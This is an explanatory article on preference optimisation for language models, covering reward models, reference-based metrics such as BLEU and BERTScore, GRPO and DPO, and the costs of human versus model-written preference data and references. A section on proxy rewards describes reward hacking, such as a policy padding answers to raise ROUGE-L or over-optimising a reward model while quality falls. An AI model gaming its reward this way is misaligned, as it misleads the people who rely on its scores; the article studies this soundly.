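# Reward models and reference-based rewards in preference optimisation: what preference pairs cost and how proxy rewards fail

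## How preference pairs, reward models and reference answers produce a reward

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Its developers then usually train it to reproduce good answers to sample requests token by token, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model can now follow instructions, but many of its answers are still ones that people would not choose. To improve them, preference optimisation gives each answer a reward, a number that should be higher for better answers, and shifts the model towards answers with high rewards. The model being trained is called the policy.

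In a board game, the rules determine the reward because they define winning and losing. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that text generation has no such rules, so developers have to construct the reward from data. For a maths problem, a stored correct result is often enough. A summary or a piece of advice has no single correct text to check against, but the reward can be built from preference pairs or reference answers. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. A reference answer is one good answer to the prompt, from a person or a stronger model, and the reward measures how closely the policy's output resembles it.

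### From a labeller's choice to a score

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a preference pair. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline. The other advises the student to say he was busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. The labeller picks the first, and the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer are stored as one entry in the dataset.

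The labeller records only which answer they preferred, so the entry would look the same if the polite answer were just slightly better, or if the labeller had liked its length and ignored its tone. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which both answers come from the SFT model, so the labels concern the sort of text that the model already writes.

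The usual bridge from such choices to a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1.0 and A should win about 73% of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give about 73%, so the scale has no natural zero. A score of 4 therefore means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

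Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that a labeller perceives each answer's true score plus some random noise, and picks the answer with the higher total. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the formula follows exactly.

A reward model is a neural network that learns to supply these scores. Developers often start from the SFT model and add a layer that outputs one number. For each preference pair they compute

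loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

and adjust the network to make the loss smaller. With the scores above and a label in favour of A, the loss is 0.31. Had the labeller preferred B, the loss would be 1.31, and the correction to the two scores would be about 2.7 times as strong. Over many pairs the network learns which features of an answer go with being chosen. It can then score an answer that no labeller has seen, from the prompt and the answer alone.

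A single score loses information when labellers disagree. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three people and three answers. Each person ranks the answers consistently, yet two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so a reward model trained on the pooled labels has to learn preferences that none of the three people holds.

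### Scores from a reference answer

Reference-based rewards build on tools that researchers originally developed to grade machine translations and summaries without waiting for human judges. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues offered their metric as a quick, cheap substitute for human evaluations of translation, which could take months.

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, one takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference answer. This share is the n-gram precision p. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a matching word brings no extra credit. The four precisions then go into a geometric mean, and a brevity penalty BP lowers the score of short outputs:

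BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if the output is longer than the reference, otherwise exp(1 − reference length / output length)

If the reference answer is "the meeting starts at nine on Monday", the output "the meeting starts at ten on Monday" matches it on six of seven words, four of six word pairs, two of five triples and one of four quadruples, for a BLEU score of 0.49. The output "we will begin at nine on Monday" has the right time but scores only 0.41, because only its last four words match the reference. Those four words alone would have perfect precision, but the brevity penalty would reduce their score to 0.47.

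BLEU was designed to pool its n-gram counts over a whole test set, but a training reward must score each output separately. Without smoothing, an output that shares no four-word run with the reference would score zero. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore smooth the counts so that partial overlap still receives some reward. BLEU can also compare an output with several reference answers to the same prompt. It then credits each n-gram up to its highest count in any one reference and uses the reference closest in length for the brevity penalty.

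For summaries the common choice is ROUGE, a family of measures of overlap with human-written summaries that *ROUGE* (2004) introduced. Its member ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its recall form,

ROUGE-L = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the reference answer

The output with the wrong time scores 6/7 (0.86), and the correct paraphrase scores 4/7 (0.57). Recall measures how much of the reference appears in the output, while precision measures how much of the output is supported by the reference. METEOR (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) matches single words more loosely, so "running" can match "run" and a word can match its synonym.

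Paraphrase was the motive for BERTScore. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the reference "people like foreign cars", for which both BLEU and METEOR rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore compares meanings by way of embeddings. A language model such as BERT converts every token into a list of numbers, a vector, that depends on the surrounding words, and tokens with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions. Write a₁ … aₘ for the vectors of the reference answer and o₁ … oₙ for those of the output, all scaled to length one, so that the product aᵢ · oⱼ is the cosine similarity of two tokens. Then

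recall R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ (aᵢ · oⱼ)

precision P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ (aᵢ · oⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall is the average of each reference token's similarity to its closest output token. Precision is the same average taken over the output tokens, each matched to its closest reference token. Suppose that a reference of two tokens finds matches of 0.9 and 0.7, and that the output has those two matching tokens plus a third whose best match is 0.2. Recall is 0.8, precision 0.6 and F1 about 0.69. The extra token lowers precision and F1 but not recall, so the choice of score matters when it is used for training.

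Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, even for unrelated sentences. Zhang and colleagues measured the average score b of a million random sentence pairs and rescaled each score to (score − b) / (1 − b), so that unrelated text scores near 0. The rescaling makes the scores easier to read but does not change the ranking of outputs.

### How a score changes the model

Supervised fine-tuning can use reference answers too, but it needs no score because it makes the reference text itself more probable. Reinforcement learning works on the policy's own outputs. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the scorer rates each one, and training makes the better ones more probable. For example, if four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, subtracting their mean of 0.5 gives advantages of −0.3, −0.1, 0 and +0.4. Training then makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely, while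 the third stays about as likely as before.

The oldest method of this kind is REINFORCE. Its update is the average over sampled answers y to a prompt x of

(R(y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the model's parameters that would raise this probability fastest, R is the reward and b is the baseline. If all rewards were positive and there were no baseline, the updates would try to raise the probability of every sampled answer, and the differences between answers would emerge only slowly from the noise. A suitable baseline reduces that noise without biasing the direction of the update. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) recommend using the mean reward of the other sampled answers as the baseline for each answer, which would give the best answer in the example an advantage of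 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53. They also treat the whole answer as one action, because only a finished answer receives a reward.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of answers to one prompt and divides each difference from the mean by the standard deviation of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The four advantages become about −1.2, −0.4, 0 and +1.6, and every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. A clipping rule limits each update. With a 20% limit, for example, a token in a good answer receives no further credit once its probability is 20% higher than when the answer was sampled.

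Because rewards are normalised within each group, only their relative spacing matters. Doubling every score, or adding 10 to each, changes nothing. The same algorithm can therefore use a BLEU score of 0.1 or a reward-model score of 7, and the narrow range of raw BERTScores is not a problem in itself. If four bad answers get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them, but if their scores differ, the algorithm reinforces the least bad one.

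GRPO is a lighter variant of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which was the standard algorithm for a long time. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models that PPO keeps loaded: the policy, a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning, the reward model, and a critic that predicts the reward to expect from an unfinished answer. GRPO replaces the critic with the group mean, which saves one large network, but it usually runs with many more samples per prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. GRPO still needs something to rate each answer, and *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model, although descriptions of GRPO sometimes wrongly say that it removes the reward model too.

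The frozen copy, or starting model, is there for the KL penalty. This term, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, charges the policy for drifting away from the model it used to be. With π₀ for the starting model, the aim of training becomes to maximise the average of

R(y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where β sets the strength of the charge. If the policy has made an answer 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is 3.0, and with the β of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, the answer loses 0.12 of its reward. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token, whereas GRPO in its original form puts it into the loss as a separate term.

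Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, which is the only text the model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ahmadian and colleagues add that a policy with no penalty loses coherence. Recent practice is less strict. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on maths problems with a rule-based answer checker, omits the penalty. Rafailov's first reason hardly applies there, because a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, does not risk becoming less accurate as the policy drifts.

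### Preference pairs without a reward model

For preference pairs there is a shortcut, direct preference optimisation or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the penalised objective above. That objective has an exact solution: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(y) / β). Read backwards, the equation turns any policy into a reward. The reward of an answer is β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels and the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

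loss = −log σ( β log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) )

Training on this loss raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, with the largest corrections on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO requires no reward model and no sampling during training, but it needs the same preference pairs that a reward model would have needed, so the cost of labelling remains.

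DPO also depends more heavily on which answers the pairs cover. Zeng and colleagues give a toy case with three possible answers. The starting model gives half its probability to each of the first two and none to the third, and the only label prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second answer's probability hits zero, even if most of the freed probability goes to the third answer, which no label covers. The penalised objective rules this out because its penalty is infinite for any answer to which the starting model gives zero probability.

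### Two meanings of "reference"

Most papers call the starting model the "reference model" and write it as π_ref. Training keeps the policy close to this frozen network. The reference model is unrelated to reference answers, which are texts that show what a good answer looks like.

The two meanings of "reference" are easiest to confuse in the names of methods. *SimPO* (2024) has "Reference-Free Reward" in its subtitle, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also calls SimPO "reference-free". In both papers, the phrase means that the method works without the frozen reference model. SimPO replaces DPO's probability ratio with the policy's own log-probability for an answer, divided by the answer's length, but it still trains on preference pairs. In *Learning from Reference Answers*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) score every output against a reference answer and state that their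 method relies on no reference model. "Reference-free" in a title therefore usually indicates a saving in memory, and readers can't infer from it who has to write the example answers. In evaluation papers, however, the phrase can describe a metric that scores a text without a reference answer.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The policy receives only a score in training, so an answer's truth or usefulness matters only as far as the score reflects it. A proxy reward is any measurable score that stands in, during training, for what people want. Reward-model scores, BLEU and BERTScore are all proxies. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that leave the real goal no better off, or worse. For instance, adding words to the end of an answer can never lower its ROUGE-L recall, so this metric doesn't penalise padding. Reward models also have weak spots, and a policy that trains against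 one for long enough can over-optimise it, so that scores keep rising while quality falls.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if an increase in the expected proxy reward can never reduce the expected true reward. They prove that, across all randomised policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, which would make that reward useless for training. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for restricted sets of policies. The theorem concerns what could happen somewhere among all policies, so it does not predict what will happen in a short training run that stays near its starting model.

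*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a threshold that is easier to apply. A policy trained on the proxy has hacked it if the policy earns less true reward than the base policy it is compared with. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic controller whose true goal is to keep total commuting time short is hacking its proxy if commutes take longer than under ordinary human driving. A chatbot that learned to pad its answers without making them worse would not count as hacking by this threshold, though most people would still say that it had gamed its reward.

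### Where the costs fall

Each route needs different data and different models. In the table below, GRPO stands for any method that samples answers and scores them.

| Route | Data | Scorer to train | Models in use besides the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with GRPO | preference pairs, then prompts | reward model | reward model, usually the starting model |
| DPO | preference pairs | none | starting model |
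| BLEU or ROUGE-L with GRPO | prompts with reference answers | none | usually the starting model |
| BERTScore with GRPO | prompts with reference answers | none, if an existing embedding model serves | embedding model, usually the starting model |

Preference labels and reference answers both cost money. A labeller who ranks five answers to one prompt produces ten pairs, and Zhao and colleagues note that the number of ranked pairs can exceed the number of prompts by an order of magnitude. Rafailov and colleagues observe that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. Chang and colleagues concede that good references for complex, open-ended requests can cost more than preference judgements, but reply that existing datasets and strong language models now supply them cheaply. Whether a reference-based reward saves money therefore depends a good deal on who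 writes the references. If a stronger model writes them, its developers very probably paid for preference data earlier, and so bore part of the labelling cost.

Reward models have to be trained, as does any reference-based scorer that learns from human or AI ratings. BLEU and ROUGE-L need no training. The compute needed to run a scorer is easy to overlook because each call uses little. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so a single pass over the questions requires scoring about 9.2 million answers. BLEU does this by counting words. BERTScore has to run an embedding model on every answer, and a reward model with billions of parameters has to process every answer in full.

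## What a fixed annotation budget buys

Two experiments from the Georgia Institute of Technology hold the budget for training data constant and compare ways of spending it. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) divides the budget between written answers for SFT and preference pairs for DPO. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) spends equal sums on preference pairs from people and on pairs from language models. Neither experiment trained a policy with a reference-based reward. A good answer costs the same to write whether a policy imitates it or is scored on resembling it, so the prices in these papers also apply to reference answers, though the performance results carry over less easily.

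### Splitting a budget between answers and pairs

Raghavendra and colleagues worked mainly with the base versions of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which have had no SFT. Budgets ran from 100 to 20,000 examples. At each size, SFT answers made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the budget, and preference pairs made up the rest. The team ran SFT and then DPO. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems. GPT-4o judged the first two by comparing each output with an answer from the test set, and automatic checks scored the other two. Including repeats on smaller models, the study took more than 1,000 training runs.

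Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. As the budget grew, the best mixtures contained more preference pairs. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. In maths, though, the best mixture beat SFT alone only modestly.

Skipping SFT worked badly, especially in maths. The base Llama model often answered a problem with just a number. After DPO on 10,000 pairs it wrote longer answers, but many rambled and accuracy improved little. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO raised results on GSM8K, the maths benchmark, by 15 to 20%. The team's explanation is that DPO penalises drift from the starting model, so if that model almost never writes out its steps, every step-by-step answer counts as drift. A little SFT changes the starting model itself. Consistent with this, a weaker penalty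 (a lower β) helped slightly in maths even without SFT.

In these comparisons, an answer and a pair each count as one example. The team therefore repeated the analysis with answers costing between a fifth of the price of a pair and ten times as much. At most price ratios, the best plan was to spend some of the budget on SFT and then a larger share on pairs. Spending most of the money on answers was best only when the budget was small or answers were much cheaper than pairs.

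All this favours preference pairs over answers that a model imitates. A reference-based reward can use the same answer to score many outputs, but the study did not measure how useful an answer is in that role.

### The bill for 10,000 prompts

Raghavendra and colleagues give a price for each kind of data. They took the human prices from earlier papers and worked out the GPT-4o prices from their own maths data, at the rates of February 2025. With one pair or one answer per prompt, 10,000 prompts cost:

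| Data | Price per item | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with human labels | $0.67 | $6,700 |
| Answers by human writers | $0.50 to $1.00 | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Pairs with GPT-4o labels | $0.0011 | $11 |
| Answers by GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $23 |

Switching from preference pairs to reference answers saves at most $1,700 with human annotators and may cost an extra $3,300. With GPT-4o, it costs an extra $12. Replacing people with GPT-4o saves more than 99% for both pairs and answers. On these figures, a developer who replaces human-labelled pairs with model-written references, which the similarity method of Zhao and colleagues can use, saves $6,677. Keeping the pairs and having GPT-4o label them would have saved $6,689, so the choice between pairs and references hardly affects the saving from replacing people.

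The GPT-4o price for a maths pair covers only the scoring of its two answers. Those answers came from a Llama model that had already gone through SFT on 1,000 answers, and GPT-4o had a reference answer in its prompt when it scored them. These cheap pairs therefore depended on written answers that somebody had already supplied.

Computing costs are negligible next to human wages, but they become noticeable next to the price of model-generated labels. Fine-tuning the 8B model on 10,000 maths examples took an hour on a graphics processor rented for $1.75. The paper reports this as $0.00001 per example, but $1.75 divided by 10,000 is $0.000175, about a sixth of the price of a GPT-4o label. GRPO takes far more computing than a pass over stored examples because it generates many samples per prompt. When models supply the data, the training method may well affect the total cost more than the choice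 between pairs and references.

The human prices in the table are less certain than they look. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the $0.67 from a price list, although Raghavendra and colleagues describe it as what an earlier team paid. Google Cloud charged about $0.11 per 50 words for classification work, and a Reddit post with two candidate summaries averaged 304 words. At that rate, a 1,000-word comparison would cost $2.20, however hard the decision. *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021) used the same price list and warned that real labelling often costs more because several people label each item or the work needs experts.

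The price of a human-written answer has an even weaker basis. It comes from *Dynabench* (2021), which lists costs of $0.50, $0.64 and about $1.00 per example, including validation, for three natural language inference datasets. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one text follows from another, and workers typically write only a single sentence per example. The $5,000 to $10,000 in the table would therefore buy 10,000 labelled sentences. Full answers to open-ended requests would cost more, so the table understates the cost of human-written references.

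More recent prices for simple labels vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) prices an annotated preference pair at $0.10 to $0.70. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 for a human label on a TikTok comment and about $0.001 for one from GPT-5.2. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers together cost £0.41 per example, a self-hosted model at most $0.0025, and GPT-5.2 Pro about $0.36. Labelling a comment is easier than comparing two long answers, so the human figures are a poor guide to the price of pairs. At GPT-5.2 Pro's price, 10,000 labels cost $3,600, more than half the human bill in the table, so replacing people saves 99% only if a cheap model is good enough for the job.

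### Human and synthetic pairs for the same money

Cheaper labels are a saving only if the resulting model is no worse. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports a test in which human raters compared summaries from two policies, one trained with human preference labels and the other with a language model's labels. The raters chose the two policies' summaries equally often, although the reward model trained on the language model's labels was less accurate. It agreed with people on 74% of held-out pairs, against 79% for the one trained on human labels.

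That experiment did not account for how many more pairs the cheaper labels could buy. Banerjee and colleagues fixed the dollar budget instead. They trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on helpfulness and summarisation. Human pairs came from existing public datasets. For the synthetic pairs, an 8B model already trained with SFT played a randomly chosen persona, wrote a conversation or a Reddit-style post, and then produced two candidate answers or summaries. A judge model, which is a language model instructed to compare answers, then labelled each pair. The judge, Qwen3 32B, compared the two candidates 32 times with their order shuffled, and the majority choice became the label.

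Each base model went through SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on the full pairs. A different judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' outputs on 2,048 test prompts with the preferred answers in the test set. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the trained model's output.

A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, and the 32 votes accounted for about 99% of that. With a single vote, a helpfulness pair would have cost about $0.0005, but its label would have been noisier. The team assumed a cost of $1.30 for each human pair. They derived this figure from a project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot, dividing its labour bill of at least $60,000 by the number of samples. This is again a price for a different kind of work. At these rates, $100 buys 76 human pairs or about 9,800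 synthetic ones for helpfulness.

On helpfulness, synthetic pairs produced high win rates at $200 to $400, and further spending added little. Olmo's win rate fell from 0.88 to 0.79 at $1,000, while the share of its answers that broke off in mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Human pairs from HelpSteer3, the best human source, left all three models close to their untrained level at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 human pairs, Llama and Qwen overtook their best synthetic results, but Olmo did not.

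The paper summarises this as a budget roughly two orders of magnitude larger, but dividing $13,000 by $200 to $400 gives a factor of 33 to 65. The true factor could be lower, because the team tested no human helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000 and the crossing point may lie anywhere in that range. The factor also depends on the assumed price of a pair. Banerjee and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied that price from $1.00 to $1.60, but at $0.67 the 10,000 human pairs would cost $6,700 and the factor would be 17 to 34. At the bottom of the Skywork range, the pairs would cost $1,000, only 2.5 to 5 times the synthetic budget.

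On summarisation, human pairs never matched synthetic data. With $13,000 of human data, Llama reached a win rate of 0.59, against 0.72 for its best synthetic result. Qwen's win rate fell from 0.41 before training to 0.20 after 230 human pairs. It recovered to 0.42 only after 6,000 pairs and reached 0.53 after 12,000, which cost $15,600. The paper suggests that a small training set damaged a skill the model already had.

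Part of the synthetic advantage at low budgets probably has little to do with who chose the better answer. Human budgets up to $1,000 bought at most 769 examples, from which a base model had to learn both how to behave as an assistant and which answers people prefer. In the same range, Raghavendra and colleagues found that SFT alone was the best use of data. The synthetic budgets bought thousands of complete answers from a model that had already learned to behave as an assistant. A developer who starts from a good SFT model might see a much smaller gap. Having people label the same synthetic answers would separate the two effects, but this study did not include that experiment.

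The use of judge models raises another doubt, especially for summarisation. When two of the authors judged 50 of the summary comparisons, they agreed with each other on 60%. The judge agreed with one of them on 78% and with the other on 66%, so it matched each of them more often than they matched each other. However, the judge was instructed to consider a summary's content only if the summary was concise and cleanly formatted. Models trained on synthetic pairs wrote summaries of 92 tokens on average, against 213 for models trained on human pairs. Since the instructions favoured shorter summaries, length could explain some of the synthetic advantage. Banerjee and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the synthetic-trained models wrote shorter outputs, but that argument requires a judge that favours long answers.

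Mixing the two sources did not help either. The team split $13,000 between human and synthetic pairs, spending 95% to 99% of it on human pairs. Synthetic pairs cost so much less that spending even 90% on human data would have bought about 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. On average, the mixtures almost always did worse than the better of the two pure sources. For Llama on summarisation, they scored 0.52 to 0.56, below both pure sources.

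Human data also varied in quality. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers its labels from Reddit scores, and a comment can score well because it is funny or visible. Models trained on it performed worse than they had before training, even after the team restricted the topics, filtered by score and limited the number of pairs per post. Models trained on HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed written guidelines, improved steadily as the budget grew.

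### One ranking and its pairs

So far each prompt has come with one pair. Developers often collect more by having labellers rank several answers, and the resulting number of pairs makes preference data sound very laborious. Ranking K answers to one prompt produces

K(K − 1) / 2 pairs

which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. At $0.67 per pair, nine answers to each of 10,000 prompts would cost $241,200.

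That sum pays for 360,000 separate jobs. Across the 36 jobs for one prompt, labellers would read the prompt 36 times and each answer eight times. In a ranking, one labeller reads the prompt and the nine answers once and puts the answers in order. If a summary has about 30 words, a Reddit post with nine summaries comes to roughly 510 words, which costs $1.13 at Google's per-word prices. Ranking the answers to 10,000 prompts would then cost about $11,300, or about three cents per pair, which is less than a twentieth of the first figure.

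Counting only the reading leaves out the work of ranking the answers, but that work also grows more slowly than the number of pairs. A labeller who has ranked A above B and B above C need not compare A with C. Sorting four items takes at most five well-chosen comparisons, and sorting nine takes at most 19.

Timings from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) support the same conclusion, although its method differs from ranking. Annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds, only 9% more, when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked. The researchers built an extra pair from each disliked passage, so the longer session produced 10.4 pairs on average, compared with one from the simple choice. Annotators evidently spent most of the time reading and thinking about the answers, which they have to do however many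 pairs result.

Labour does increase with the number of pairs when a developer pays for each pair as a separate job. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a price of ¥6.3 per pair, with three annotators on each, and about ¥150 for a prompt with nine answers. (All 36 pairs would cost ¥227 at that rate, so ¥150 covers about 24 of them.) GPT-3.5 labelled the same prompt for ¥0.32, but its labels on maths problems were right only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. A multi-stage procedure raised that accuracy to 80% and the average cost per prompt to ¥0.35.

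Pairs from one ranking carry less information than the same number of separate judgements. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, but they all depend on one person's ordering, so one badly misjudged answer can make up to eight pairs wrong. The number of pairs therefore overstates both the information in a preference dataset and the labour behind it.

### When the work needs experts

Crowdworker prices apply to work that almost anyone can do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, gives prices for both writing and judging specialist work. The tasks were written by people with 14 years of experience on average, and they call for documents such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. Across the 220 public tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to produce the work, which costs $361 at the median wage for the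 occupation. Another expert needed an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's version, which costs $86. According to the paper, people this experienced would charge more than the median wage.

At these prices, 10,000 expert-written references cost $3.61 million and 10,000 expert assessments cost $860,000. With crowdworkers, pairs and references seemed to cost about the same. With experts, a reference costs about four times as much as an assessment, so moving from pairs to references adds $2.75 million. Most chatbot requests need far less than seven hours of work, and both totals would be lower for shorter answers. The ratio might also change, since writing time and checking time may not fall by the same proportion.

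Estimates of expert time are also rough. Patwardhan and colleagues report a median of 5 hours to complete a public task. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for *GDPval* tasks and 4.0 hours for a newer set of 83 tasks with more source material. Even if experts wrote a reference in half the time the $361 figure assumes, it would still cost about twice as much as an assessment.

A cheaper plan is to let a model write the reference and have an expert check it. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the cost of this arrangement for models of 2025. If experts rate the model's work above the human version with probability w, and one attempt costs M to generate and R to review, then repeating attempts until one is good enough costs on average

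(M + R) / w

GPT-5 had a w of 0.39 and cost less than a dollar per attempt, so each accepted answer costs about $220, roughly 40% less than the $361 for an expert's own work. If the expert allows the model only one attempt and does the task personally when it fails, the saving falls to about 15%. A model with a w of 0.8 would reduce the cost of an accepted answer to about $108, but nearly all of that would still pay for the expert's time. Without any checking, 10,000 GPT-5 answers would cost about $7,600, and most of them would be worse than an expert's.

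Models can also take over expert comparisons. *GDPval* trained an automatic grader that agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 71%. The paper still does not treat the grader as a full substitute for expert graders.

The sums above also apply only if a developer needs as many references as pairs. A reference answer is useful only for its own prompt, so training on 100,000 prompts with a reference-based reward takes 100,000 references. A reward model, however, can score answers to prompts that no labeller has seen. If 10,000 expert comparisons were enough to train a good one, they would still cost $860,000 for the larger prompt set, while expert-written references would cost $36.1 million. References could still be the better choice in a profession that keeps good examples of its work, because it has already paid for those documents.

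## Skywork-Reward-V2 and the cost of a strong reward model

The cost estimates for expert work assumed that 10,000 comparisons could train a good reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, from July 2025, describes strong reward models trained on far more. The company Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public datasets and used the 26 million that passed its checks to train eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It released the models' weights.

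Language models had written the prompt, the answers or both in over 99% of the pairs. The team tried to generate new answers to the collected prompts but could not afford it at this scale, so it spent the labelling budget on checking which of two existing answers was better.

### From human labels to 26 million pairs

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, language models first noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities the user would want, and how to judge that particular case. Human annotators then used these notes to check labels, starting with 80,000 pairs that Skywork already had. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult language models on other points, but had to make the final decision themselves. The paper calls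 the pairs that people verified "gold" and those that language models labelled "silver".

Each round had three steps:

1. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, a search program fetched similar unchecked pairs, and it fetched more of them where the reward model had done badly. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice, the number was 8 for p ≤ 0.5 and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A pair that the model got wrong thus brought in eight new ones, a pair with p = 0.6 brought in four, and a pair with p = 0.95 just one.
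3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model voted repeatedly, and the team merged the votes across models.

The second stage processed the remaining 39 million or so pairs without any human labelling. The best reward model from the first stage ranked the two responses in each pair. If its ranking matched the original label, the pair could stay as it was; otherwise, language models labelled it again. A second filter used another reward model, trained only on gold pairs. It kept a pair if the original label matched this model's ranking and also matched either the first reward model's ranking or the language models' label. About 5 million pairs passed this filter with no new labelling.

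The team also tried reversing the labels of pairs that the filters had rejected, so that the "worse" answer became the preferred one. When people checked samples from this stage, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

### What the human labels added

Skywork judged its reward models mainly by accuracy, which is how often a model gives its highest score to the answer that a benchmark marks as best. In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs left the reward model no better than one trained on the small starting set. Checking made the difference. After the eight rounds of the first stage, average scores were:

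| Training data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by a reward model and language models, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed labels | 83.0 |

"Human guidance" here means labels from annotators with good tools. In a smaller test, the starting model scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4. The score was 72.1 when annotators also had the written descriptions, and 74.2 when they had search engines and language models as well. The annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition, and reward models trained on those sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 from plain human labels may be noise. A developer who pays for quick choices between two answers shouldn't expect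 Skywork's results.

In the most quoted result, an 8B model overtook the earlier open leader, a 70B model called INF-ORM, after training on only 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the checked 16-million-pair mixture. Selecting those pairs relied on the full pipeline's gold labels and reward models, so 290,000 is not the number of labels one has to buy. The finished 8B model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for INF-ORM.

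### The bill

Annotating a pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators worked over about nine months, and fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. At the paper's lowest and highest estimated prices per pair, the arithmetic for 500,000 pairs is:

500,000 × $0.10 = $50,000

500,000 × $0.70 = $350,000

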